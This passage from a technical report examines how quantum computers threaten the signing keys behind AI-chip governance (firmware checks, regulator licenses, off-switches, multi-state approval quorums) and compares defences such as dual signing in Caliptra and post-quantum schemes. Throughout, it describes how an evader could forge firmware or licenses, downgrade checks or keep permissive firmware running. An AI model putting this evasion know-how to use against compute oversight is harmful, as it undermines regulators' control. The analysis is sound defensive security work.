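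Spreading trust over 100 keys would cost the manufacturer little. It could attach 100 signatures to each firmware file, which would add 9,600 bytes with P-384, and each chip would check only the one that matched its own key. For licenses, the regulator would look up the chip's batch and sign with the matching key. Keys fixed in a chip's circuits would cost more, because each new key would require a new version of at least one mask used to print the chip.

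Regional keys protect less against a single evader, whose chips probably come from one region. But they limit the damage in other regions, and each government could hold the key for its own territory.

The manufacturer must generate the keys independently. Many cryptocurrency wallets derive many keys from one parent key to simplify backups. Babbush and colleagues explain that under the ordinary form of this method, anyone who knows the parent's public key and recovers one child's private key can calculate the parent's private key, and then all the other private keys. If a manufacturer derived 100 batch keys this way, an attacker might need to break only one of them to get the rest.

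### Identities issued by the data-center operator

The root key that certifies chip identities is another single point of failure. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, would let a data center operator certify devices itself. When a chip arrives, the operator checks the manufacturer's certificate and any other evidence that the chip is genuine, then issues its own certificate for the chip's key. From then on, verifiers in that data center rely on the operator's root key.

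The operator has to trust the manufacturer's root only on the day it issues the certificate. Someone who recovered the manufacturer's root key years later could still certify chips that don't exist, but verifiers that accepted only the operator's root would reject them. To fool those verifiers, the attacker would have to recover a key in the operator's chain, and that key would work only for that operator's chips.

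The attacker would have to break both keys if verifiers required both roots, but only the easier one if they accepted either.

For governance, the more serious problem is that the operator may be the party under inspection. An evader with its own root would not need a quantum computer to certify chips that don't exist. A regulator or an independent inspector should therefore issue the certificates. The draft allows this in principle, because a device can have several certificate issuers, including a customer who only rents it. An inspector could certify each chip during a visit, and a certificate issued before any CRQC existed would rely on a manufacturer's signature that nobody could yet forge.

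An inspector's signature that used an elliptic curve would later have the same weakness, unless the inspector also kept a list of the public keys it had certified. Operators would face practical problems too. Devices have little room for certificates, so the draft doesn't require them to supply the intermediate ones, and verifiers have to get those elsewhere. The draft doesn't cover how to revoke a certificate.

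### Independent roots from several states

Several states could each certify the same chips. An attacker would need to break a key in one state's chain to deceive that state, and a key in every state's chain to deceive them all. No state would have to trust another's key management.

Aarne and Petrie apply the idea to the rules themselves. They consider AI chips with a guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This small, separate processor checks or restricts what the AI chip does. A few major states or groups of states would act as "approvers". The manufacturer would install their public keys during assembly, and the processor would accept new firmware only if every approver had signed it. With three approvers and P-384 keys, an outsider would need three hours on the fast machine or three months on the slow one to break all three keys.

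An approver state that owns a quantum computer would have one fewer key to break, because it already holds one. In general, a group of *c* colluding signers has to break only k − *c* keys. This matters in an international agreement because the parties bound by the rules are also among the most likely to own an early quantum computer.

For states that distrust each other's hardware, Aarne and Petrie suggest two guarantee processors, one designed and made by each rival bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version with three processors from different manufacturers, which would vote when they disagreed. If each processor accepted only firmware signed by its own manufacturer, an outsider would have to break two keys in either design. But in the two-processor design, each bloc holds its own key and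 would need to break only the other's, so the design protects against a rival bloc no better than a single key would.

The extra hardware raises the cost of security. Aarne and Petrie illustrate this with an increase from 5% to 10% of the device's cost, which they do not expect to make the idea unworkable.

### Backup keys hidden behind a hash

A manufacturer can delay attacks on its spare keys by storing only their hashes in the chip and keeping the public keys secret until it needs them.

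To use a spare key, the manufacturer signs new firmware with it and includes the public key in the file. The chip hashes the public key, compares the result with its stored hash, and then checks the signature. Caliptra, the open design for chip security blocks, already compares supplied keys with a stored hash.

Whether the spare keys stay hidden depends on what the hash covers. In version 1.1 of the CHIPS Alliance's design, the chip needs every key in the set to recompute the hash, so the first firmware release reveals the spares. In version 2.1, the chip hashes "descriptors" of the keys instead. If a descriptor lists a separate hash for each key, the firmware file needs to include only the key in use.

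Hidden keys help honest owners recover after someone breaks the manufacturer's current key. Once the manufacturer learned of the break, it could sign new firmware with a spare and have owners burn the fuse that retires the old key. Owners would have about a month to install the update before the new key was also at risk if the attacker had a slow machine, or about an hour if the machine was fast. A quorum of spare keys published together would multiply those times by the number of signatures required.

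Hiding the spares does nothing against an evader, whose chips would go on accepting the old key.

The manufacturer also has to guard the public keys as carefully as the private ones, which is unusual. A test version of the firmware sent to a board maker, or a certificate request sent to a supplier, could reveal a spare public key years before its first official use.

### Rotating keys faster than they break

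If a manufacturer or regulator replaced each key before an attacker could finish breaking it, any key the attacker broke would already have expired. The attacker can start as soon as the public key appears, and several techniques can shorten the attack.

Completing the first half of the attack in advance halves the wait after a new elliptic-curve key appears. For P-384, the wait would be about half an hour on the fast machine and about two weeks on the slow one, if the slow machine could hold the prepared state that long. Weekly rotation would then defeat one slow machine, but not 11 working together if they got the 6.5-fold speed-up that Babbush and colleagues cite, which would cut two weeks to about two days.

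An attacker cannot prepare for an RSA key in this way, but nine surface-code machines could share the runs of the attack and break an RSA-3072 key in about a day and a half instead of two weeks.

Rotation also works only if chips stop accepting the old key. Aarne and Petrie propose that each firmware version expire, for example after three months, and that a chip lock itself if its owner hasn't installed the next one. This would force ordinary owners to install new versions, but a locked chip must still be able to accept an update, which it checks with the keys it already holds. An evader could therefore let the chip lock, finish breaking the old keys, and then sign an update for it.

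To close the gap, the chip would need to know from the start when each key is valid, and to have a clock that the owner cannot set back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists a reliable clock among the features a guarantee processor should ideally have. The chip could store a single 48-byte value in place of the 313 weekly keys needed for six years, using a tree of hashes like those in public certificate logs. Each signature would then include nine more hashes, or 432 bytes, to show that its key belonged to the current week.

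Existing designs allow far fewer changes. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* notes that a chip with a fixed store of keys can use only those its maker provided in advance. The CHIPS Alliance allows for four elliptic-curve keys in Caliptra. If they were spread over six years, each would last 18 months, and even a slow quantum computer could easily break a key in that time.

Keys would have to be rotated more often than every half hour to protect against a fast quantum computer. A regulator's server could generate keys at that rate, but offline chips depend on licenses that someone may carry to them on a physical drive. These licenses would often arrive after their keys had expired.

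Rotating a key doesn't help if a permanent key certifies each replacement. For example, a regulator might use one long-lived root key to certify a new license key every week. An attacker would break the root key instead and certify their own license key.

### Deadlock, storage and theft

For a fixed number of signers, requiring more signatures makes a message to a chip harder to forge but easier to block. In a k-of-n quorum, an attacker needs k keys to forge a message, while n − k + 1 signers can block one by refusing to sign or by losing their keys. With five signers, a rule of three means that forging takes three keys and blocking takes three refusals. If all five have to sign, forging takes five keys, but one refusal is enough to block.

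The danger is greatest in schemes where firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver who had found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign any further updates, which would lock everyone else's chips. They suggest letting a smaller group, such as a majority or even one approver, extend the life of the current version. But if one approver could grant an extension, an evader with a quantum computer would need to break only one key to keep old, more permissive firmware running indefinitely. Changing the rules would still require all the keys.

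Aarne and Petrie see a similar risk even without a quantum computer, because an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers. They propose keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. This would not stop someone who had recovered the key, since they could sign on an ordinary computer.

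Lost keys can do as much harm as refusals. *Embedded Off-Switches* notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the authorisation keys would disable the chips permanently. It recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. It also recommends licenses that last for days, which would give regulators time to restore a broken connection.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. Five P-384 public keys take 480 bytes, but a chip can store just one 48-byte hash of them if the firmware supplies the keys. Three signatures take 288 bytes, which would fit in the 384-byte signature field in NVIDIA's startup message, though the chip's fixed code would not check for three. In the off-switch design, thousands of circuits each hold a copy of the public key, and four more 256-bit-curve keys would add roughly 2,000 bits of read-only memory to each. At about one transistor per bit, that would enlarge a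 40,000-transistor circuit by around 5%.

More keys can mean more places for a thief to look. With a quorum, a thief who steals one key of three still cannot forge anything, but each batch key unlocks some chips by itself. Storing 100 batch keys in one vault would be cheaper to guard, but a single burglary could then expose them all. A thief may therefore care more about the number of vaults than the number of keys, though the number of keys still matters to a quantum attacker.

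State reuse and batching would let an attacker break several keys together faster than breaking each one separately. With state reuse, a 3-of-5 quorum that seemed to take three hours to break might take two. Signers can prevent the reuse by choosing different curves, but this makes the checking code on the chip more complicated.

### Who should hold the keys

Proposals for governing chips differ in how widely they share control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes licensing in which a single regulatory authority periodically renews each chip's permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states to set the rules. Chandra and colleagues list a threshold of stakeholder representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent as possible holders of the license key, and treat the choice as a basic assumption of the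 system.

Petrie argues that chip manufacturers should probably not decide who gets licenses, because they might, for example, want to avoid bad publicity from refusing a customer. His firmware design still gives them final control over licensing, because they sign the firmware.

Aarne and Petrie prefer a small set of major states, all of which must sign. They argue that under majority voting, the other states could outvote one member and pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly in that country. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. Smaller states could share a single key as a bloc. Requiring unanimity makes rules slow to change, and the approver most tolerant of risk effectively decides how strict they can become.

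They also discuss a license scheme in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power. They don't expect anyone to use this veto regularly, but it would give bargaining power to countries that had fallen behind. A bloc with a quantum computer could recover its rivals' license keys, keep its own chips running whatever they decided, and still withhold licenses from everyone else.

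## Moving the most valuable keys to post-quantum signatures first

Extra elliptic-curve or RSA signatures only delay an attacker who has a quantum computer. Post-quantum signatures have no known efficient quantum attack, so moving a key to one would remove it as a target. No manufacturer could replace every key soon, because each of the millions of chips already sold has its own device key. But an attacker who can break only a few keys will concentrate on the shared ones, and there aren't many. NVIDIA probably has a dozen or two for each generation of chips, counting the firmware-signing keys, the certificate-authority keys, and the keys used to approve firmware and answer queries.

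Replacing those few keys would remove most of what the attacker could gain. In the ranking of targets, the root key scored nearly three million times higher than a device key. Once the shared keys were replaced, the attacker would again have to break one device key per chip. Cloudflare expects attackers to prefer long-lived keys and recommends upgrading those first.

Most shared keys also sign rarely. A manufacturer signs firmware a few times a year, and a root key may sign only a handful of certificates in its lifetime. A signature of several kilobytes adds little to a firmware file of several megabytes. License keys are the exception, because a regulator would sign with them all day.

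### LMS, SLH-DSA and ML-DSA

According to Żarski and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its standards for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in August 2024 and had already approved LMS.

LMS uses only a hash function. In Caliptra's version, the signer writes the message's 192-bit hash as 48 hexadecimal digits and adds three check digits. For each digit, the signer holds a secret 24-byte number, and the public version is that number hashed 15 times in a row. To sign the digit 9, the signer releases the number hashed nine times. The verifier hashes it six more times and checks that the result matches the public version. A forger can't reverse the hash to sign a smaller digit, and the check digits prevent a forger from hashing further to sign a larger one.

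Each set of secret numbers can safely sign only one message, so an LMS key combines many sets, 32,768 in this case, in a tree of hashes. The signer must keep a permanent record of which sets have been used, because signing two messages with the same set could let an attacker forge signatures on other messages.

SLH-DSA stacks several layers of such trees. They are so large that the signer can pick a random place in them for each message without recording which places it has used, but the signatures are about ten times as long.

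ML-DSA depends on a different problem. Its public key contains a grid of numbers and the result of multiplying that grid by a secret list of small numbers and adding small errors. Cryptographers believe that recovering the secret list is hard even for a quantum computer. A signature is another list of small numbers, and the verifier uses multiplication to check that it fits the message and the public key.

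The table's sizes for the first three schemes come from CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification for the chip's fixed code. The hash counts are averages calculated from each scheme's parameters.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Work to check one signature | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-384, for comparison | 96 | 96 | Several hundred curve additions | No practical limit |
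| LMS | 48 | 1,620 | About 400 hashes | 32,768 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | About 60 polynomial multiplications | No practical limit |
| SLH-DSA-192s | 48 | 16,224 | About 3,000 hashes | 2<sup>64</sup> |

None of these checks would noticeably slow a chip's startup. A security processor that computed a million hashes a second would need 0.4 milliseconds for LMS and 3 milliseconds for SLH-DSA. A regulator checking reports from a whole fleet has more to verify, but Doroz (2025), in *Accelerated Quantum Supercomputing and Post-Quantum Cryptography*, measured 3.5 million ML-DSA-87 checks a second on one H100 using large batches.

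### Which scheme suits which key

LMS fits firmware well. Its public key is only 48 bytes, and at one release a day, 32,768 signatures would last 90 years. SLH-DSA would work too, since its 16-kilobyte signature is still small beside the firmware. The IETF's *Adapting Constrained Devices for PQC* (2026), a draft guide for small devices, expects embedded products to use SLH-DSA mainly for checking firmware, with slow key generation done elsewhere. The US National Security Agency (NSA) doesn't include SLH-DSA in CNSA 2.0, its list of algorithms for national security systems. For firmware, the list allows LMS, the closely related XMSS, and ML-DSA-87.

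SLH-DSA suits a root key better than LMS because it doesn't require a record of which one-time sets have been used. A root key may leave its vault only once every few years, handled by staff who weren't there the last time. If the LMS record were lost or out of date, they could reuse a set, which could let an attacker forge signatures. SLH-DSA's longer signatures and slower checks hardly matter because the verifier is an ordinary computer.

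Provisioner keys, which certify individual chips at the factory, sign millions of times. An LMS key of this size would run out of signatures within days, so ML-DSA suits provisioner keys better. Switching the root, model and provisioner keys to ML-DSA-87 would add about 26 kilobytes to each chip's certificate chain.

License keys would sign even more often. If 10 million chips each needed a new license about every eight days, a regulator would issue 1.3 million a day and exhaust the LMS key in 36 minutes. With ML-DSA-87, the day's signatures would total about 6 gigabytes. The regulator could instead gather a day's licenses into a tree of hashes and sign only the top hash with LMS. Each license would then carry the shared signature and 21 hashes, about 2,100 bytes, less than half the length of an ML-DSA-87 signature. But owners would have to apply before the day's batch closed. Cloudflare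 plans to use the same idea for website certificates from mid-2027.

Choosing a post-quantum signature scheme is harder for off-switches built into a chip's circuits, where thousands of small blocks each store the public key. An ML-DSA-87 key would take 20,736 bits of read-only memory in every block, enlarging a 40,000-transistor block by about half. An LMS key would take 384 bits, but the block would also need a hashing circuit.

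No regulator has a license key yet, so a licensing scheme could use post-quantum signatures from the start. Valsorda argues that it no longer makes sense to deploy any new scheme that isn't post-quantum.

### Requiring both signatures

Dual signing means that a chip requires a post-quantum signature in addition to its old P-384 one. If someone recovered the P-384 private key with a quantum computer, the chip would still refuse to run their forged firmware because it would lack the post-quantum signature. If someone instead found a flaw in the post-quantum scheme, the P-384 signature would still protect the chip until a cryptographically relevant quantum computer exists.

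The protection disappears if the chip accepts either signature, because an attacker who recovers the P-384 key can sign with that alone. The same thing happens if the chip supports both schemes but lets the firmware file set which one is used, because the attacker will write the file. Forcing a system back to its weaker option is called a downgrade attack, and Cloudflare warns that adding post-quantum cryptography without switching off the old kind leaves systems open to it. Websites struggle to switch it off because they have to serve old browsers. A chip manufacturer doesn't have this problem, since it writes both the firmware and the code that checks it.

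Valsorda thinks most systems shouldn't keep the old signature alongside an ML-DSA one, because dual signatures take too much time and add too much complexity. The old signature would help only if somebody broke ML-DSA with an ordinary computer before quantum computers arrived, which he considers unlikely. He makes an exception for systems that can already carry several signatures from separate keys, where requiring both the old and new signatures is easy.

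Firmware can easily meet that condition, and there is more reason for caution in a chip than on a website. A website can change algorithms in an afternoon, whereas a check in a chip's fixed code lasts as long as the chip. Żarski and colleagues report that the designers of HAWK, a newer signature scheme, withdrew it in July 2026 after a published attack made its keys much easier to recover. Like ML-DSA, HAWK is based on lattices, and it had passed two rounds of NIST's evaluation. The attack doesn't break ML-DSA, which has had far more scrutiny, but a manufacturer that used ML-DSA alone in a chip it couldn't change would have no other protection if ML-DSA were broken later.

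### How Caliptra checks two signatures

Caliptra, the open design for the security block inside a chip, requires dual signing. Its fixed code checks a firmware file in this order:

1. It hashes the list of the manufacturer's keys that comes with the file, covering both the P-384 keys and the post-quantum ones, and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses.
2. It confirms that the two keys in use match entries on the list and that no fuse has retired them.
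3. It checks the P-384 signature and stops if the signature is wrong.
4. It checks the LMS or ML-DSA-87 signature and stops if that is wrong.
5. It does the same with two signatures from the chip's owner.
6. It compares the firmware itself with hashes in the part of the file that the signatures cover.

The second signature is useful because of the fuse hash in the first step. If only the P-384 signature authenticated the post-quantum public key, an attacker who had recovered the P-384 private key could substitute their own post-quantum key. With the hash, the chip would reject that key.

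The manufacturer burns a fuse setting that selects LMS or ML-DSA, and the file format doesn't allow a P-384 signature alone, so a forger can't choose a weaker option. With ML-DSA-87, the four signatures and their public keys take up about 15 kilobytes. Only a short header is signed, so the signature work doesn't grow with the size of the firmware. The owner's signatures protect a cloud company against unwanted updates, but they don't help a regulator, because an evader who owns the chips holds the owner's keys.

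Older versions were less strict. In Caliptra 1.x, a fuse setting determined whether the chip checked LMS signatures as well as P-384 ones. A brief by the security company Thales also describes LMS as optional in 1.x. A manufacturer could therefore sell a chip with Caliptra 1.x and no quantum protection for its firmware. CHIPS Alliance removed the setting in version 2.0.

Version 2 also covers identities. According to the design's main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, each device certificate carries both a P-384 and an ML-DSA-87 signature. The device identity can't be renewed and its certificate is valid until the year 9999, so a classical signature alone would be a poor choice.

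CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the hardware design on 15 October 2025, and it still appears to be the current release. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), engineers from Microsoft, Google and other organisations were due to present work on version 2.2 at a conference in October 2026, but the changes they described concern a USB connection and more thorough testing of the design.

### What can still change in a chip already sold

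Whether a chip can move to post-quantum signatures depends on what its manufacturer put into its fixed code. A few products already check these signatures there. *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs* (Ivezic, 2026) describes Agilex 3 and 5 as the first general-purpose family of FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure, to do so in hardware. A chip with Caliptra 2.x would also be in this group.

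Other chips have a post-quantum check in their fixed code that is switched off, such as a chip with Caliptra 1.x and the LMS setting disabled. If the manufacturer kept the fuse writable, an update could burn it, and the fixed code would then require both the P-384 and post-quantum signatures. Burning a fuse is permanent, so an attacker who later recovered the P-384 key couldn't reverse it. But the update has to reach the chip before an attacker recovers the key, and someone evading the rules would refuse to install it. A regulator that licensed chips could withhold licenses from any chip that hadn't burned the fuse, which would work as long as nobody could forge the licenses.

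NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs seem to have only a classical check on the FMC, the first replaceable firmware, because their startup message has no room for a post-quantum signature. NVIDIA can still add post-quantum checks to later stages by signing an update with its current key. The table shows how much of that added protection would remain if an attacker recovered the current key.

| Part of the system | What an update can do now | What someone with the old firmware-signing key could do later |
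|---|---|---|
| Check on the FMC | Nothing, because fixed code does it | Sign any FMC |
| Check on the main firmware | Add a post-quantum signature | Sign an FMC that skips the new check |
| Check on licenses | Install a post-quantum license key | Sign firmware with no license check |
| Rollback counter | Shut out older firmware that lacks the new checks | Give forged firmware a higher version number |
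| Certificates and verifiers' software | Replace the root and reissue certificates, outside the chip | Nothing directly, because verifiers keep their own copy of the root |

An update is still worthwhile because it blocks attacks that don't involve the firmware-signing key. If a regulator's license key used P-384, an evader with Hopper chips could break it in about an hour on a surface-code quantum computer. If the license key were post-quantum, the evader would have to break Hopper's RSA-3072 firmware-signing key instead, which would take two weeks. On Blackwell, whose firmware-signing key seems to be P-384, the evader would need about an hour either way.

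Two examples outside AI show the limits of an update. Espressif (2026), which makes small wireless chips, built a prototype that keeps the existing elliptic-curve check on startup and adds an ML-DSA check on the application. The ML-DSA signature covers both the application and its elliptic-curve signature. But the prototype keeps the chip's original chain of trust, so an attacker with the elliptic-curve key could presumably sign a bootloader (the program that loads the application) that omits the new check. *Post-Quantum Signed and Encrypted Boot on AMD Versal with wolfBoot* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes a bootloader that verifies every firmware image with ML-DSA-87 before running it on one of AMD's reconfigurable chips. That check is only as strong as whatever the chip uses to verify the bootloader.

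Manufacturers can also put the check on a separate chip. Microchip's TS50x controllers hold a system's main chip in reset until they have verified the firmware in its flash memory, using post-quantum signatures, P-384 or both, according to Help Net Security's *Microchip expands Trust Shield with PQC-ready root of trust* (2026). This protects an honest owner well from tampered firmware. It is weaker against an evader who owns the board because, according to Caliptra's main specification, someone with reasonable skill and physical access can bypass a separate security chip. On a GPU like Hopper, it would also not check the firmware that the host computer supplies later.

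### Deadlines and the working life of a chip

Official deadlines and company targets differ by several years.

| Date | Set by | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | NSA | National security systems should prefer CNSA 2.0 algorithms for signing software and firmware |
| January 2027 | NSA | New purchases for national security systems must comply with CNSA 2.0, with some exceptions |
| 2029 | Google and Cloudflare | Each company aims to finish its own migration |
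| 2030 | NSA | National security systems should use only CNSA 2.0 algorithms to sign software and firmware |
| 2030 | NIST | RSA-2048 and others of similar strength become deprecated |
| 2035 | NIST | All RSA and elliptic-curve signatures become disallowed |

The NSA's dates apply to national security systems and the companies that supply them, and NIST's mainly bind federal agencies. Neither set requires a manufacturer to change the keys in commercial AI chips. NIST's 2030 step, in the schedule Doroz presented in January 2025, doesn't affect RSA-3072 or P-384, so the keys in today's GPUs would remain acceptable until 2035.

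Google and Cloudflare chose 2029 as their target for post-quantum migration after the March 2026 estimates for breaking elliptic-curve keys. Cloudflare reports that Google now prioritizes signatures over encryption, and takes this as a sign that Google is worried about a cryptographically relevant quantum computer as early as 2030. Cloudflare's plan has separate steps in 2026, 2027 and 2028 because replacing signatures means waiting for other companies to replace theirs.

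For chips, the important date is when the fixed code becomes final. Petrie expected new hardware features to take two to four years to reach the market. A GPU whose design started in early 2027 would therefore go on sale between 2029 and 2031, and if its generation stayed in service for six to nine years, it would retire between 2035 and 2040. In EEWorld's *Securing the future*, Brette Mullenaux of Microchip similarly notes that electronic products in general fix their cryptography early, so those designed now may keep it for decades.

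If a CRQC appears in 2030, as Google worries it could, owners of chips first sold in 2026 with only a classical signature check could run forged firmware on them for two to five years. This is less likely under Gershteyn and Alber's estimate, but the manufacturer has to decide whether to add a post-quantum check years before anyone knows which forecast was right.

The firmware-signing key needs attention first, even on chips where it is the slowest to break, because only new hardware can fully protect it. The root key, the manifest keys and the license key can wait for a software update, though there is little reason to delay them.

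### What chip makers have announced

As of December 2026, none of the five largest designers of AI chips appears to have announced a data-centre AI chip whose fixed code requires a post-quantum firmware signature. NVIDIA offers customers software that runs post-quantum algorithms quickly on its GPUs, but this doesn't affect how the GPUs check their own firmware. Judging by the key lengths Tabi listed, the Rubin generation still has a classical signature on the FMC, although it may have another check elsewhere.

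Suppliers of the parts around the GPU have moved faster. Lattice Semiconductor has released Sentry 5.0, which protects the firmware on server boards in AI data centres and supports ML-DSA, LMS and XMSS (Help Net Security, *Lattice Sentry 5.0 brings quantum-resistant firmware security to AI data centers*, 2026). Rambus sells a security block for data-centre and AI chips that is built around an unmodified Caliptra core and supports post-quantum algorithms (EEWorld, *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust*). A company designing an AI chip today could buy a suitable component instead of developing one, but it would need a Caliptra 2.x core to be sure of dual signing.

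Attestation is in a similar position. Valsorda wrote in 2026 that the keys and roots behind hardware attestation were not post-quantum and that he had heard of no progress in replacing them. He concluded that hardware changes so slowly that replacements may not be ready in time, and he expects to treat attestation as little more than a secondary defence. Caliptra's dual-signed certificates show that a design exists, but not that AI chips with such certificates are on sale.

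The NSA's purchasing rule may be the first real pressure on GPU makers to adopt post-quantum signatures. From January 2027, GPUs for national security systems would need compliant signatures unless an exception applied, and GPU makers could sell the same chips to other customers.
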